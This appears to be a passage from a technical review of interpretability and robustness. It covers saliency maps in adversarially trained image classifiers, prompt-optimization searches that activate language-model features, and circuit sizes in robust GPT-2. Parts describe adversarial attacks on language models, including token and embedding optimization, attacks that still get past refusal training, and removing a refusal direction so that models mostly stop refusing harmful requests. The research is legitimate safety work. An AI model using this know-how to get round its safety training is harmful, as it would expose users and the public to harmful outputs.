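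Lunk and colleagues found that gradients did become sparser with larger attack budgets in deeper networks, including ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Training on CIFAR10 against attacks of limited total length did not produce the same increase in measured sparsity. Engstrom and colleagues used this type of attack, so sparsity is unlikely to explain why their visualizations became recognizable.

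Lunk and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of linear classifiers by Bhusal and colleagues. In that analysis, adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and more stable when the input changed, but could make them less stable with respect to the output.

### Do clean maps identify the pixels that matter?

A map can look convincing without reflecting how the network works. Kim and colleagues cite guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient calculation and produces sharp images. Earlier research showed that this method partly reconstructs the input, regardless of the network's decision.

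They therefore tested saliency maps by removing pixels. They used the map for each CIFAR10 image to rank its pixels by importance, replaced 10% to 90% of them with a constant value, and trained a new network on the altered images. If the ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked pixels should lower accuracy a lot, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should lower it only a little.

Maps from networks trained against stronger attacks generally did better on both tests. The exception was the plain gradient of networks trained against attacks of limited total length, in the test that removed the least important pixels. Better maps also tended to come from less accurate networks. Both tests measure whether the marked pixels help a newly trained network, which may not use the same pixels as the original. The results therefore support the claim that robust gradients mark informative parts of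 an image, but are weaker evidence that they explain the original network's decisions.

### Does training for clean gradients make a network robust?

If robustness produces clean gradients, the reverse might also hold. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by giving each training image a target saliency map. Besides the usual classification loss, training rewarded a gradient that pointed in the same direction as the target and penalized a large gradient:

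loss − λ₁ cos(g, t) + λ₂‖g‖.

Here g is the gradient of the correct class score, t is the target map, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. The best targets came from an adversarially trained network. Noack and colleagues averaged its gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and set weak values to zero. They also tried maps from a standard network and pixel-scrambled maps from the adversarially trained one.

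The results for CIFAR10 were as follows. The attack could change each pixel by at most 4/255.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Target maps from a standard network | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Scrambled maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Intact maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% |
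| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Much of the gain came from making the gradient smaller, since even scrambled maps raised accuracy under attack to 29.2%. Intact maps added another 17 percentage points, so the pattern in the map matters too. Adversarial training was better on both measures. On handwritten digits, training with intact maps did slightly better than adversarial training under the strongest attack, but accuracy was only about 11% with either method.

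The experiment doesn't fully separate clean gradients from robustness, because the best maps came from a network that was already robust. Those maps may have passed on information about which patterns resist attack, as well as how to make a gradient readable. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, also trained networks directly to have aligned gradients. The networks became more robust across several datasets and architectures, and better alignment went with greater robustness. Training for either property therefore seems to improve the other, though clean gradients don't guarantee that a network will withstand an attack.

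### Can people predict what a robust network responds to?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested how useful visualizations are rather than how they look. Its nine networks included a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. Participants did the task of Borowski and colleagues, predicting which of two photographs activates a unit more. As in their study, the reference images were either photographs or visualizations, and the two were compared.

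For each network, the researchers picked 84 units at random from different layers and collected answers from at least 63 people recruited online. Each person completed 40 trials, and 30 people judged each unit. About 76,000 answers across all the networks passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. With visualizations, they did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did better on the robust network than on every other network tested with visualizations except GoogLeNet, for which researchers had originally tuned the visualization method. But photographs helped more than visualizations for every network tested with both, including the robust one.

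The study did not directly test the images that Engstrom and colleagues produced. Its visualizations came from a constrained search instead of plain gradient ascent, and it sampled units from many layers instead of only the last hidden one. Participants might find unconstrained images from a robust network more or less useful than the ones they saw.

With photographs, most differences between the networks were not statistically significant. If the robust network's units had detected much simpler concepts, they should also have been noticeably easier to predict from photographs. Adversarial training may therefore help mainly by letting the search find better images of units that are not much easier to understand.

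The researchers also ran a harder version of the task, using slightly less extreme photographs drawn from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy with visualizations fell almost to chance for the two networks they tested, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on images with captions. They did not test the robust ResNet-50 this way, so the study shows an advantage for it only on the easiest comparisons.

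### A search far outside the training budget

The attacks that Engstrom and colleagues used in training moved an image a distance of at most 3. A visualization that takes 200 steps of length 1 can move its starting image up to 200, more than 60 times as far. If it starts from noise, it may never come near a training image.

The theories described above don't cover such long searches. Wang and colleagues study gradients near a decision boundary, and the proof by Srinivas and colleagues applies to tiny changes around an image. Engstrom and colleagues found that training with a small budget still changed how the network responded to images far from its training data. Their results from noise and unfamiliar classes are good evidence for this, but they don't prove that every component of a robust network has a readable maximum. As described earlier, a simple classifier could distinguish a robust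 network's visualizations from photographs almost perfectly.

### The cost of using a robust network

The robust models were less accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard models in both comparisons by Engstrom and colleagues. The attacks used in testing had the same limit on how much they could change an image as those used in training.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
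|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet, robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget may avoid much of this loss of accuracy. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports aligned gradients in networks trained with low budgets, which had accuracy comparable to standard networks but little robustness. Lunk and colleagues (2026) similarly found that at small budgets, accuracy stayed close to that of standard training, while the gradients were already smaller and sparser. Neither paper tests whether people can better predict the behaviour of hidden components in these networks.

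Adversarial training would produce a different network even if it didn't reduce accuracy. A component in the robust ResNet-50 may not have a counterpart in the standard one, and the two networks may use different patterns to reach the same answer. If the standard network relies on non-robust features, adversarial training discourages the use of the patterns a researcher would need to find. A clear visualization of the robust network could then mislead researchers about the standard one.

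The two networks must also behave differently on many ImageNet photographs. The standard ResNet-50 was 18 percentage points more accurate, so for at least 18% of the test photographs, only the standard network gave the right answer. Studying the robust network cannot explain why the standard one classified those photographs correctly.

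## What happens when the method is applied to language models?

Activation maximization can find text that strongly activates a component of a language model. Without a constraint, the search usually returns a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of several languages. This gibberish is often more useful than the static found in images, because it may contain a recognizable word or phrase that explains the activation. The search is harder to run on text than on images, though, because a program cannot change text in tiny steps.

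### Why the gradient can only suggest replacements

A language model receives text as tokens and looks up a fixed vector of numbers for each one. Gradient ascent could adjust these vectors as it adjusts pixels, but almost every vector it could reach corresponds to no token. Replacing each vector with the nearest token's vector gives text again, but can lose most of the activation. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) names this as a main reason earlier attempts failed.

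The alternative is to keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient to estimate what a replacement would do. If a and b are tokens with vectors Eₐ and E_b, and gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the vector at position i, then replacing a with b at that position changes the activation by roughly

(E_b − Eₐ)·gᵢ.

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token at every position. For a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that covers 600,000 possible replacements.

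The estimate assumes that the activation changes linearly between one token's vector and another's, which is often false. Suppose there are only two tokens, whose vectors are the single numbers 0 and 1, and the activation at x is 4x(1 − x). The slope at 0 is 4, so the formula predicts that switching from the token at 0 to the token at 1 will raise the activation by 4, but both tokens give an activation of 0. Adjusting x directly would reach the maximum at 0.5, where there is no token.

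### Searching one token at a time

Thompson and colleagues therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacements, and then run the model to see which ones work. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends an earlier search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which looks only for a high score. EPO also rewards fluency. It maximizes

f(t) − λC(t), where C(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

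Here f(t) is the component's activation on the prompt t, and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. C is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low when the text is predictable. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
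3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and replace one token in each copy with a token from the list.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies to measure their real activations and cross-entropies.
5. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search escape from local maxima.

Using several values of λ gives the researcher a choice of prompts, from fluent text with modest activations to gibberish with high activations. For one neuron, the search found a garbled prompt with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16, and a readable prompt with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The garbled prompt scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.3 to 7.0), but the readable one scores higher at λ = 1 (3.9 to 2.0).

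### What fluent dreaming found

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model, and used the same model's probabilities for the fluency term. They maximized the scores of output tokens, the activations of individual neurons, and the activations along random directions in the residual stream.

Making the model predict "dog" required banning that word from the prompt, because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. One of the more fluent results was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your". Less fluent prompts scored higher and contained the word "canine".

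The layer 10 neuron in the example above responds to phrases that introduce examples. Over 60 runs, the search found "for example", the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of short passages from the model's training data, its prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of that data. But the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start, so a single run could have missed the pattern. Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron at levels below 5, so someone who looked only at the strongest prompts would miss them.

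A neuron in layer 3 was harder to interpret. The prompts that activated it most strongly contained list numbers, words such as "modules" and "subsystem", and the word "depending", with no obvious connection between them.

Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO matched the random directions more closely than the best of 100 million tokens of real text did. Nobody had reason to think these directions represented a concept, so a successful search is not evidence that a direction represents one. With cross-entropy limited to 6, real text did slightly better.

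### How fluency compares with an image constraint

The fluency term has the same form as the image penalty λR(x), but it penalizes improbable text instead of fine detail. It is even more similar to a constraint based on a learned image model, because C is the negative logarithm of the prompt's probability, divided by the prompt's length.

It also shares that constraint's weakness, since the most probable text can be untypical of text in general, just as the plain grey square was untypical of random noise. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) point out in *ContextBench* that prompts with very low cross-entropy often repeat the same word.

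Fluency constraints may matter less for text than smoothness constraints do for images, because the two have to remove different things. A search over pixels can make thousands of changes that are individually invisible, while a search over 12 tokens can make only 12, all visible to a reader. Weak influences may still add up inside the network, but they have to come from those visible tokens.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested this on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They used GCG to find prompts that strongly activated each of 60 features, with and without a fluency penalty, and three raters scored how clearly each prompt showed the feature's pattern. The penalty made no significant difference. Without it, prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.645), whereas in images a high activation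 often comes with static.

The raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its dataset examples, so they could recognize a pattern in gibberish that they might otherwise have missed. One rater was an author of the paper. The experiment is evidence that gibberish can contain the right pattern, but it doesn't show that a person could always find it without this help.

### Better searches, and different ways to score them

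Cardoso and colleagues also measured how reliably the gradient predicts which tokens will improve the prompt. Among the top 1,024 tokens at a position, lower-ranked tokens improved the prompt almost as often as higher-ranked ones, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from near the top. Repeated runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation on real text.

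Their method, ADAPT, is designed to address both problems. It first builds prompts from tokens that the model considers likely, and it keeps several groups of prompts separate so that one early high-scoring prompt doesn't displace the others. It then alternates between token replacements suggested by the gradient and those suggested by the model's own predictions. On 486 SAE features, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% and a higher activation than EPO for 78.6%.

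ContextBench compares methods on 205 SAE features from Gemma and Llama models, and counts only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. On a sample of texts, cross-entropy correlated closely with human ratings of fluency (0.94). Within that range, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features and beat the strongest dataset examples on 95.1%. Cardoso and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with GCG ahead of EPO on 63.2% of features, but they compared raw activations and gave GCG six independent attempts. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether the comparison excludes prompts that aren't fluent.

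Graham and colleagues improved EPO by letting another model rewrite several tokens at once. In one version, GPT-4o periodically writes variations of the current prompts. In the other, the program freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random ones, and a diffusion language model fills in the rest. These versions beat ordinary EPO on 57% and 60% of features. Rewriting helps because some improvements need several changes at once, and a search that replaces one token at a time may reject the first change. For the same reason, these methods largely failed at another benchmark task when they had to find a hidden phrase of several tokens.

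Some of the prompts corrected existing interpretations. One feature's published description was misleading, and the search showed that the feature mostly responded to the number "1". Other prompts exploited shortcuts. In one task, EPO could rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan to make the model describe the plan as "rash". EPO's sentence mentioned shingles, fever and headache, so the model predicted "rash" in the sense of a skin condition. The optimization succeeded and revealed a real association in the model, but not the one the researchers were looking for.

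Researchers can also use such searches to change a model's behaviour. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) searches for fluent prompts that move a model's activations away from directions associated with traits such as sycophancy.

### Training a model to write the prompts

All these methods start a new search for each component. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, instead train a copy of a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to take any direction v and write text that activates it. The copy first learns from pairs of directions and matching texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to

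s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, hₜ(x)),

where hₜ(x) is the original model's activation at token t of the text x. They call the trained copy a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). Like an image generator, it limits the search to inputs that a trained network tends to produce. The reward contains no fluency term, yet a separate language model found its texts slightly more probable than the passages that produced the target activations.

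To compare methods, the researchers took activations from web text outside the MAEM's training data and measured how closely each method's text reproduced them. They tested GCG and EPO on 64 of these activations and the other methods on 486.

| Method | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| GCG | 0.390 |
| EPO | 0.396 |
| Best match in 10 million tokens of web text | 0.572 |
| MAEM, one text | 0.759 |
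| MAEM, best of eight texts | 0.822 |

EPO lost to real text here, although it beat dataset examples on nearly every feature in ContextBench. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A whole activation combines many features, so the text has to activate all of them and little else, while ContextBench scores the activation of a single feature and ignores the other features. The targets also came from web text, which gives a search through web text an advantage.

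Across 512 SAE features, the best of eight MAEM texts activated the target feature in 89% of cases, but exceeded its highest activation in the 10 million tokens in only about 30%. MAEM never activated 6.5% of the features, even in 64 attempts. It failed much more often on features related to lists and tables than on those related to topics, perhaps because a direction alone doesn't specify the layout needed to activate the feature.

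MAEM texts were better than real texts for recognizing which known concept a direction represents, but worse for describing what activates a feature. For 334 directions that represented known concepts, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right concept from ten options 95.8% of the time after reading eight MAEM texts, compared with 61.4% for texts from the web. When another model used MAEM texts to write descriptions of SAE features, the descriptions identified 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the lower score to a lack of variety in the MAEM texts, since the training rewards only the strongest match. A similar problem arose with images for one feature, where those that activated it most strongly showed tennis balls and those that activated it less showed courts.

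### Do SAE features stay active when the wording changes?

SAE features are popular targets because each is supposed to represent one concept. If so, a feature should stay active when a text is changed slightly in a way that preserves the concept. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily changing one token could alter which features are active.

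The experiments used existing SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, with four collections of short texts. Each combination of model, SAE and collection was tested on 200 pairs of unrelated texts. A search similar to GCG replaced one token or added one at the end. The search was run separately for each position and the results were averaged, so someone who chose the best position could have a larger effect than the average shows. The main measure was the share of the most active features that two texts had in common.

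In the largest Gemma model, one adversarial token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. When the search aimed to imitate an unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. The researchers also targeted individual features and could switch more than 60% of those they selected, or about 90% when the goal was to turn an active feature off. They consistently failed to turn on the features with the lowest activations, probably because many of those never activate on any input.

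Li and colleagues argue that the model itself hardly changed. Simple classifiers trained on its activations could still recognize broad properties of the altered texts, such as whether a headline was about business. The share they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This test is coarse, because changing "profits" to "losses" leaves a headline about business, yet a good set of features should reflect the difference. The test also used only the model's activations, and the model's summaries of the original and altered texts sometimes differed.

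Replacing a word with a synonym is a fairer test of whether features follow meaning. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 such replacements, and the overlap in active features fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. None of the features selected for this test switched on or off. Ordinary rewording therefore changes many of the active features but seems to leave the strongest ones active.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, explain this pattern for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features. They measured how often a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, an older, smaller language model, they enlarged the SAE from 3,072 features to 12,288 and raised k from 32 to 128. The rate fell from 65.0% to 58.5% for rare features, and fell less, from 99.8% to 95.6%, for features active on at least half of inputs.

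Varying the two settings separately showed that k caused nearly all of the decline. A larger k includes features with scores close to the cutoff, where a slight change in wording can move them below other features. One feature ranked 128th, just inside the limit, and dropped to 155th after the sentence was paraphrased. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

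Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs to keep active features ranked above these competitors when the wording changed. On new texts, the rate for rare features in GPT-2 rose from 46.7% to 55.5%. It rose by only 1.7 percentage points in a Qwen model and fell slightly in a Gemma model, so the training is at best a partial solution.

Features can also disappear when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that these features were mostly rare, triggered by surface details of the text, and contributed little to reconstructing the model's activations. Features that reappear are safer targets for a search.

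Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that routing a model's activations through an SAE makes the model's behaviour harder to manipulate with optimized text. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the findings above, because it concerns what the model does with the reconstructed activations. The features inside the SAE could still change from one wording to the next.

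A researcher who finds a prompt that activates a rare feature can test it by rewording it and checking the feature's score before the SAE applies its cutoff. If the score barely changes but the feature is no longer active, other features have taken the k places. If the score falls sharply, the feature probably depends on the exact words.

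## Does adversarial training make language models easier to reverse-engineer?

Adversarial training may make language models easier to reverse-engineer, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment on a small model. After adversarial training, GPT-2 Small used fewer features on a simple task, and a smaller set of connections could reproduce its behaviour almost completely. When a rougher reproduction was enough, the ordinary model needed the same number of connections as the adversarially trained one, or fewer.

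Bereska (2024) proposed comparing the internal computations of robust and standard models in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*. Elimadi studied toy networks but left open whether real robust models would be easier to interpret. Elimadi (2026) then made the comparison on a language model in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*.

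### Attacking vectors instead of words

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every batch of data, and searching for adversarial text is slow. R2D2, an early method for language models, ran the model about 2,565 times to find each adversarial prompt. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the token vectors instead. If E(tᵢ) is the vector for token i, the attack replaces it with

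E(tᵢ) + δᵢ, where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The permitted vectors form a ball of radius ε around the original. Almost none of them correspond to a real token, but training doesn't require readable text. Each attack took ten gradient steps, and training as a whole used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models to refuse harmful requests under such attacks. On average, the models also became more robust to attacks made of real text, but an attack that rephrases prompts in ordinary language still often succeeded against two of them.

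Elimadi used the same kind of attack but applied it to ordinary text prediction. Training minimizes

L = (1 − α)L_clean + αL_adv,

where L_clean is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_adv is the same loss under attack, and α sets the balance. The attack uses projected gradient ascent, as for images. It starts each δᵢ at a random point in its ball and takes ten steps of length ε/4, moving δᵢ back to the nearest point in the ball whenever it leaves.

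### A matched pair of models

Two networks trained separately from scratch would differ in many ways unrelated to robustness. Elimadi therefore started every model from the same published version of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and trained each on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One model had ordinary training and six had adversarial training, with α at 0.2 or 0.5 and ε between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token vector.

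An earlier attempt to train from scratch failed. After 9.9 billion tokens, the standard model scored only 55.4% on the main task, compared with 99.7% for the published GPT-2 Small. Elimadi also tried training with a one-step attack, but the resulting model had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step one, so it had learned to resist only the weaker attack.

The main task is indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. After "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a key to", the right name is "Anna". The model's score is its logit (raw output) for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. All seven models chose the right name at least 99.4% of the time, so failure at the task would not explain a smaller circuit in a robust model.

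To check robustness, Elimadi required the loss under the ten-step attack to be within 0.10 of the loss under a one-step attack. Four of the six adversarially trained models passed. Elimadi chose the one with α = 0.5 and ε = 10%, because its loss rose least under attack. The increase was 0.362, compared with 1.642 for the standard model. Because the loss is a natural logarithm, the attack typically divided the probability of the correct next token by about 1.4 in the robust model and 5.2 in the standard one.

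### Fewer active features

Elimadi trained SAEs on the residual stream of both models, about two thirds of the way through the network. Each SAE had 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active per token. The mean squared reconstruction error was 1.160 for the standard model and 1.129 for the robust one, a reduction of 2.65%. The difference was consistent across three SAEs per model.

The reduction in reconstruction error is small, and it doesn't closely follow robustness. Two of the adversarially trained models had almost identical losses under attack, but their reconstruction errors differed by 0.019, about 70% of the gap between the standard model and the most robust one.

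As with the robust image classifiers discussed earlier, the lower error may only mean that the activations vary in fewer ways. Elimadi found a change of this kind without using an SAE. If λᵢ is the variance of the activations along their i-th most variable direction, it falls roughly as

λᵢ ∝ i^(−a).

The exponent a, averaged over layers, rose from 0.923 in the standard model to 0.987 in the robust one, so the variance was slightly more concentrated in a few directions. This supports the claim that the robust model's activations are simpler, but it doesn't show that its features overlap less.

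The difference in the number of active features was larger. Elimadi counted every SAE feature that was active at the names or the final word in any of the task's prompts. The count fell 26%, from 1,612 to 1,196, and the decline was steady as robustness increased across the seven models. Each prompt may have activated fewer features, or the prompts may have shared more of them, as they would if the robust model represented different names more similarly.

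Elimadi then used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the score. The top 276 features accounted for 90% of the total in the robust model, compared with 343 in the standard one. A researcher would therefore have fewer features to inspect in the robust model, although they make up a similar share of its active features (23%, compared with 21% in the standard model). Elimadi did not test whether people found the robust model's features easier to understand.

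### How many connections reproduce the behaviour?

A network could combine simple features in a complicated way, so Elimadi also looked for circuits, which are subsets of the network's internal connections that reproduce a behaviour to a stated degree. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 layers of neurons. Elimadi counted 32,491 connections among the heads, the neuron layers, the input and the output.

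To test a circuit, the program runs the model on a normal prompt but gives every connection outside the circuit the value it would have on a corrupted prompt, in which the two names are swapped. If Y is the score, the faithfulness of a circuit with k connections is

F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)).

Suppose the full model scores 4 on a clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of (2.8 + 4)/8, or 85%. Faithfulness is 100% for a perfect circuit and 0% for one that has no effect.

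Elimadi ranked the connections by estimated importance and measured faithfulness at 16 circuit sizes. The larger ones gave these results.

| Connections kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

At a threshold of 70%, the standard model needs 512 connections and the robust model needs 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 and the robust model needs 1,000. At 95%, the standard model needs 16,000, about half of all its connections, and the robust model needs 2,000.

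The threshold matters so much because the standard model's faithfulness barely rises between 1,000 and 8,000 connections, so any threshold within that narrow range of faithfulness turns a small difference in faithfulness into a large difference in circuit size. With 1,000 connections, the models are only four percentage points apart, but only one passes the 90% threshold. The robust model's faithfulness falls by five points between 2,000 and 4,000 connections, so if a circuit counted only when all the larger ones tested also reached 95%, the robust model would need 8,000 connections instead of 2,000.

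Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a circuit, because it reproduces the behaviour too poorly. By that standard, the robust model never does worse. But 85% is a convention, and someone who wants only a rough account of the behaviour would find the standard model at least as easy to study.

The circuit sizes are also approximate, because Elimadi tested no sizes between 512 and 1,000 connections or between 2,000 and 4,000. At 90%, the standard model's circuit could therefore be about two to eight times as large as the robust model's.

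### A possible problem with the zero point

A circuit with one connection leaves almost everything corrupted, so its faithfulness should be close to 0, but the reported value is −97% for the standard model and −98% for the robust one. Neither value changes with two or four connections. Elimadi suggests that negative values arise because the ranking doesn't account for whether a connection raises or lowers the score, so a small circuit may contain connections that lower it.

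It is hard to see how one connection could have such a large effect. In the example above, a faithfulness of −97% would require a score of about −11.8, nearly three times the full model's score of −4 on the corrupted prompt. With a corrupted score of 0 in the formula instead of −4, the same faithfulness would correspond to a score of −3.9, about what an almost fully corrupted model should produce. The formula may therefore have used the wrong baseline.

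Rescaling the published values so that the one-connection circuit counts as 0 changes the comparison. At the 85% threshold, the standard model now needs fewer connections than the robust model (512 against 1,000). At 90%, both need 1,000. At 95%, the robust model still needs fewer, with 1,000 against at least 4,000. Its advantage in nearly complete circuits would therefore remain after this correction, but it would begin at a higher threshold.

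### Simpler circuits, or circuits that are easier to find?

Finding the smallest circuit would mean testing an enormous number of combinations of connections. Elimadi instead used EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients. It multiplies the difference between a connection's values on the clean and corrupted prompts by the average gradient of the score at several points between those prompts. If these estimates are more accurate for the robust model, its circuits could look smaller only because the method misses equally small ones in the standard model.

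There is reason to expect this. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed a simpler form of gradient estimate. Replacing an activation a with a + δ changes the score M by

∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where the matrix H describes how the gradient itself changes. The estimate includes only the first term, so its error comes mainly from curvature. If the true effect is δ + 2δ² and δ is 1, for example, the estimate is 1 but the true effect is 3. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network's response, not from the component that the researcher changes.

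In image classifiers, adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this on a CIFAR10 network by estimating the eigenvalues of H, which give the curvature in different directions, for the loss with respect to the pixels. They were much smaller after adversarial fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also raised the network's accuracy from 38.0% to 61.0% under a one-step attack, and from 0.5% to 57.2% under a seven-step one. The one-step attack was then nearly as effective as the seven-step one, as it would be if the loss were nearly linear. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that training against attacks of four or more steps makes the loss more linear, while training against one or two steps leaves it extremely non-linear.

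Elimadi's models follow the same pattern. The gap between the one-step and ten-step losses was 0.907 in the standard model and 0.041 in the robust one. This gap measures curvature with respect to the token vectors, and the connections inside the network may behave differently. EAP-IG also averages gradients over five points, which should remove some of the error. A better ranking should help at every size, but the robust model did worse at every size tested from 64 to 512 connections.

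Elimadi measured faithfulness by running each circuit, so it does not depend on the estimates. The robust model therefore does have a circuit of the reported size, but the standard model may have a smaller circuit than the one EAP-IG found. Zhang and Wang's correction for curvature, which reduced errors by up to 82% in a model with eight billion parameters, could help test this. If the robust model's advantage came entirely from better estimates, it would still help researchers who have to use gradient-based tools, but it would not mean that the model's computation was simpler.

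### How far does the result generalize?

All four robust models that passed the robustness check needed fewer connections than the standard model at 90% and 95%. In a second pair, trained on a different collection of web text, the robust model needed 1,000 connections at 90% and the standard model needed 4,000. At 95%, they needed 2,000 and 8,000. But Elimadi compared all the robust models in the main set with the same standard model, did not repeat that model's training, and searched for circuits with a single set of 200 prompts.

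Circuits can change considerably with the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts for three tasks, including this one, in GPT-2 Small and two Llama models. On average, two circuits for the same task shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that this overlap should average at least 80%, based on at least 100 resamples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that different sentence templates activate different circuits. A circuit that covers several templates may be large because it combines several smaller ones.

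In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit's size, as well as the connections it contains, can vary without a difference in the computation. They extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of tokens from five models. The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger than those for common ones, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others, and a shared core gave nearly all of the performance.

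Elimadi's second task offers little independent support. The model must complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year, and its score is the total probability it gives to valid years minus the total it gives to invalid ones. The robust model's circuit needed 2,000 connections to reach 95% faithfulness, while the standard model's needed 8,000. But the robust model was also much worse at the task, scoring 0.442 against 0.671, so its circuit may be smaller because it has less behaviour to reproduce. Elimadi does not use this task as evidence for the main result.

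### Attacks on hidden layers

Latent adversarial training changes the activations inside a model instead of its token vectors. Suppose f is the part of the model up to some layer and g is the rest, so that the output is g(f(x)). The attack looks for a small δ that makes

g(f(x) + δ)

as bad as possible, and training then teaches the model to behave well despite it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version, which uses pairs of harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt.

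Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one trained against attacks on its token vectors, and one trained against attacks on its fourth layer (latent adversarial training). For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they measured the difference in each model's activations and found the directions that accounted for most of the variance in those differences. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the standard model and 49% after training on token vectors.

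They then removed the average difference between harmful and harmless requests from each model's activations and tested the models on 520 harmful requests. The model with latent training still refused 16.9%, the standard model 20.4%, and the model trained on token vectors 38.1%. The difference between the first two could be chance, but training on token vectors seems to have made refusal harder to capture with a single direction.

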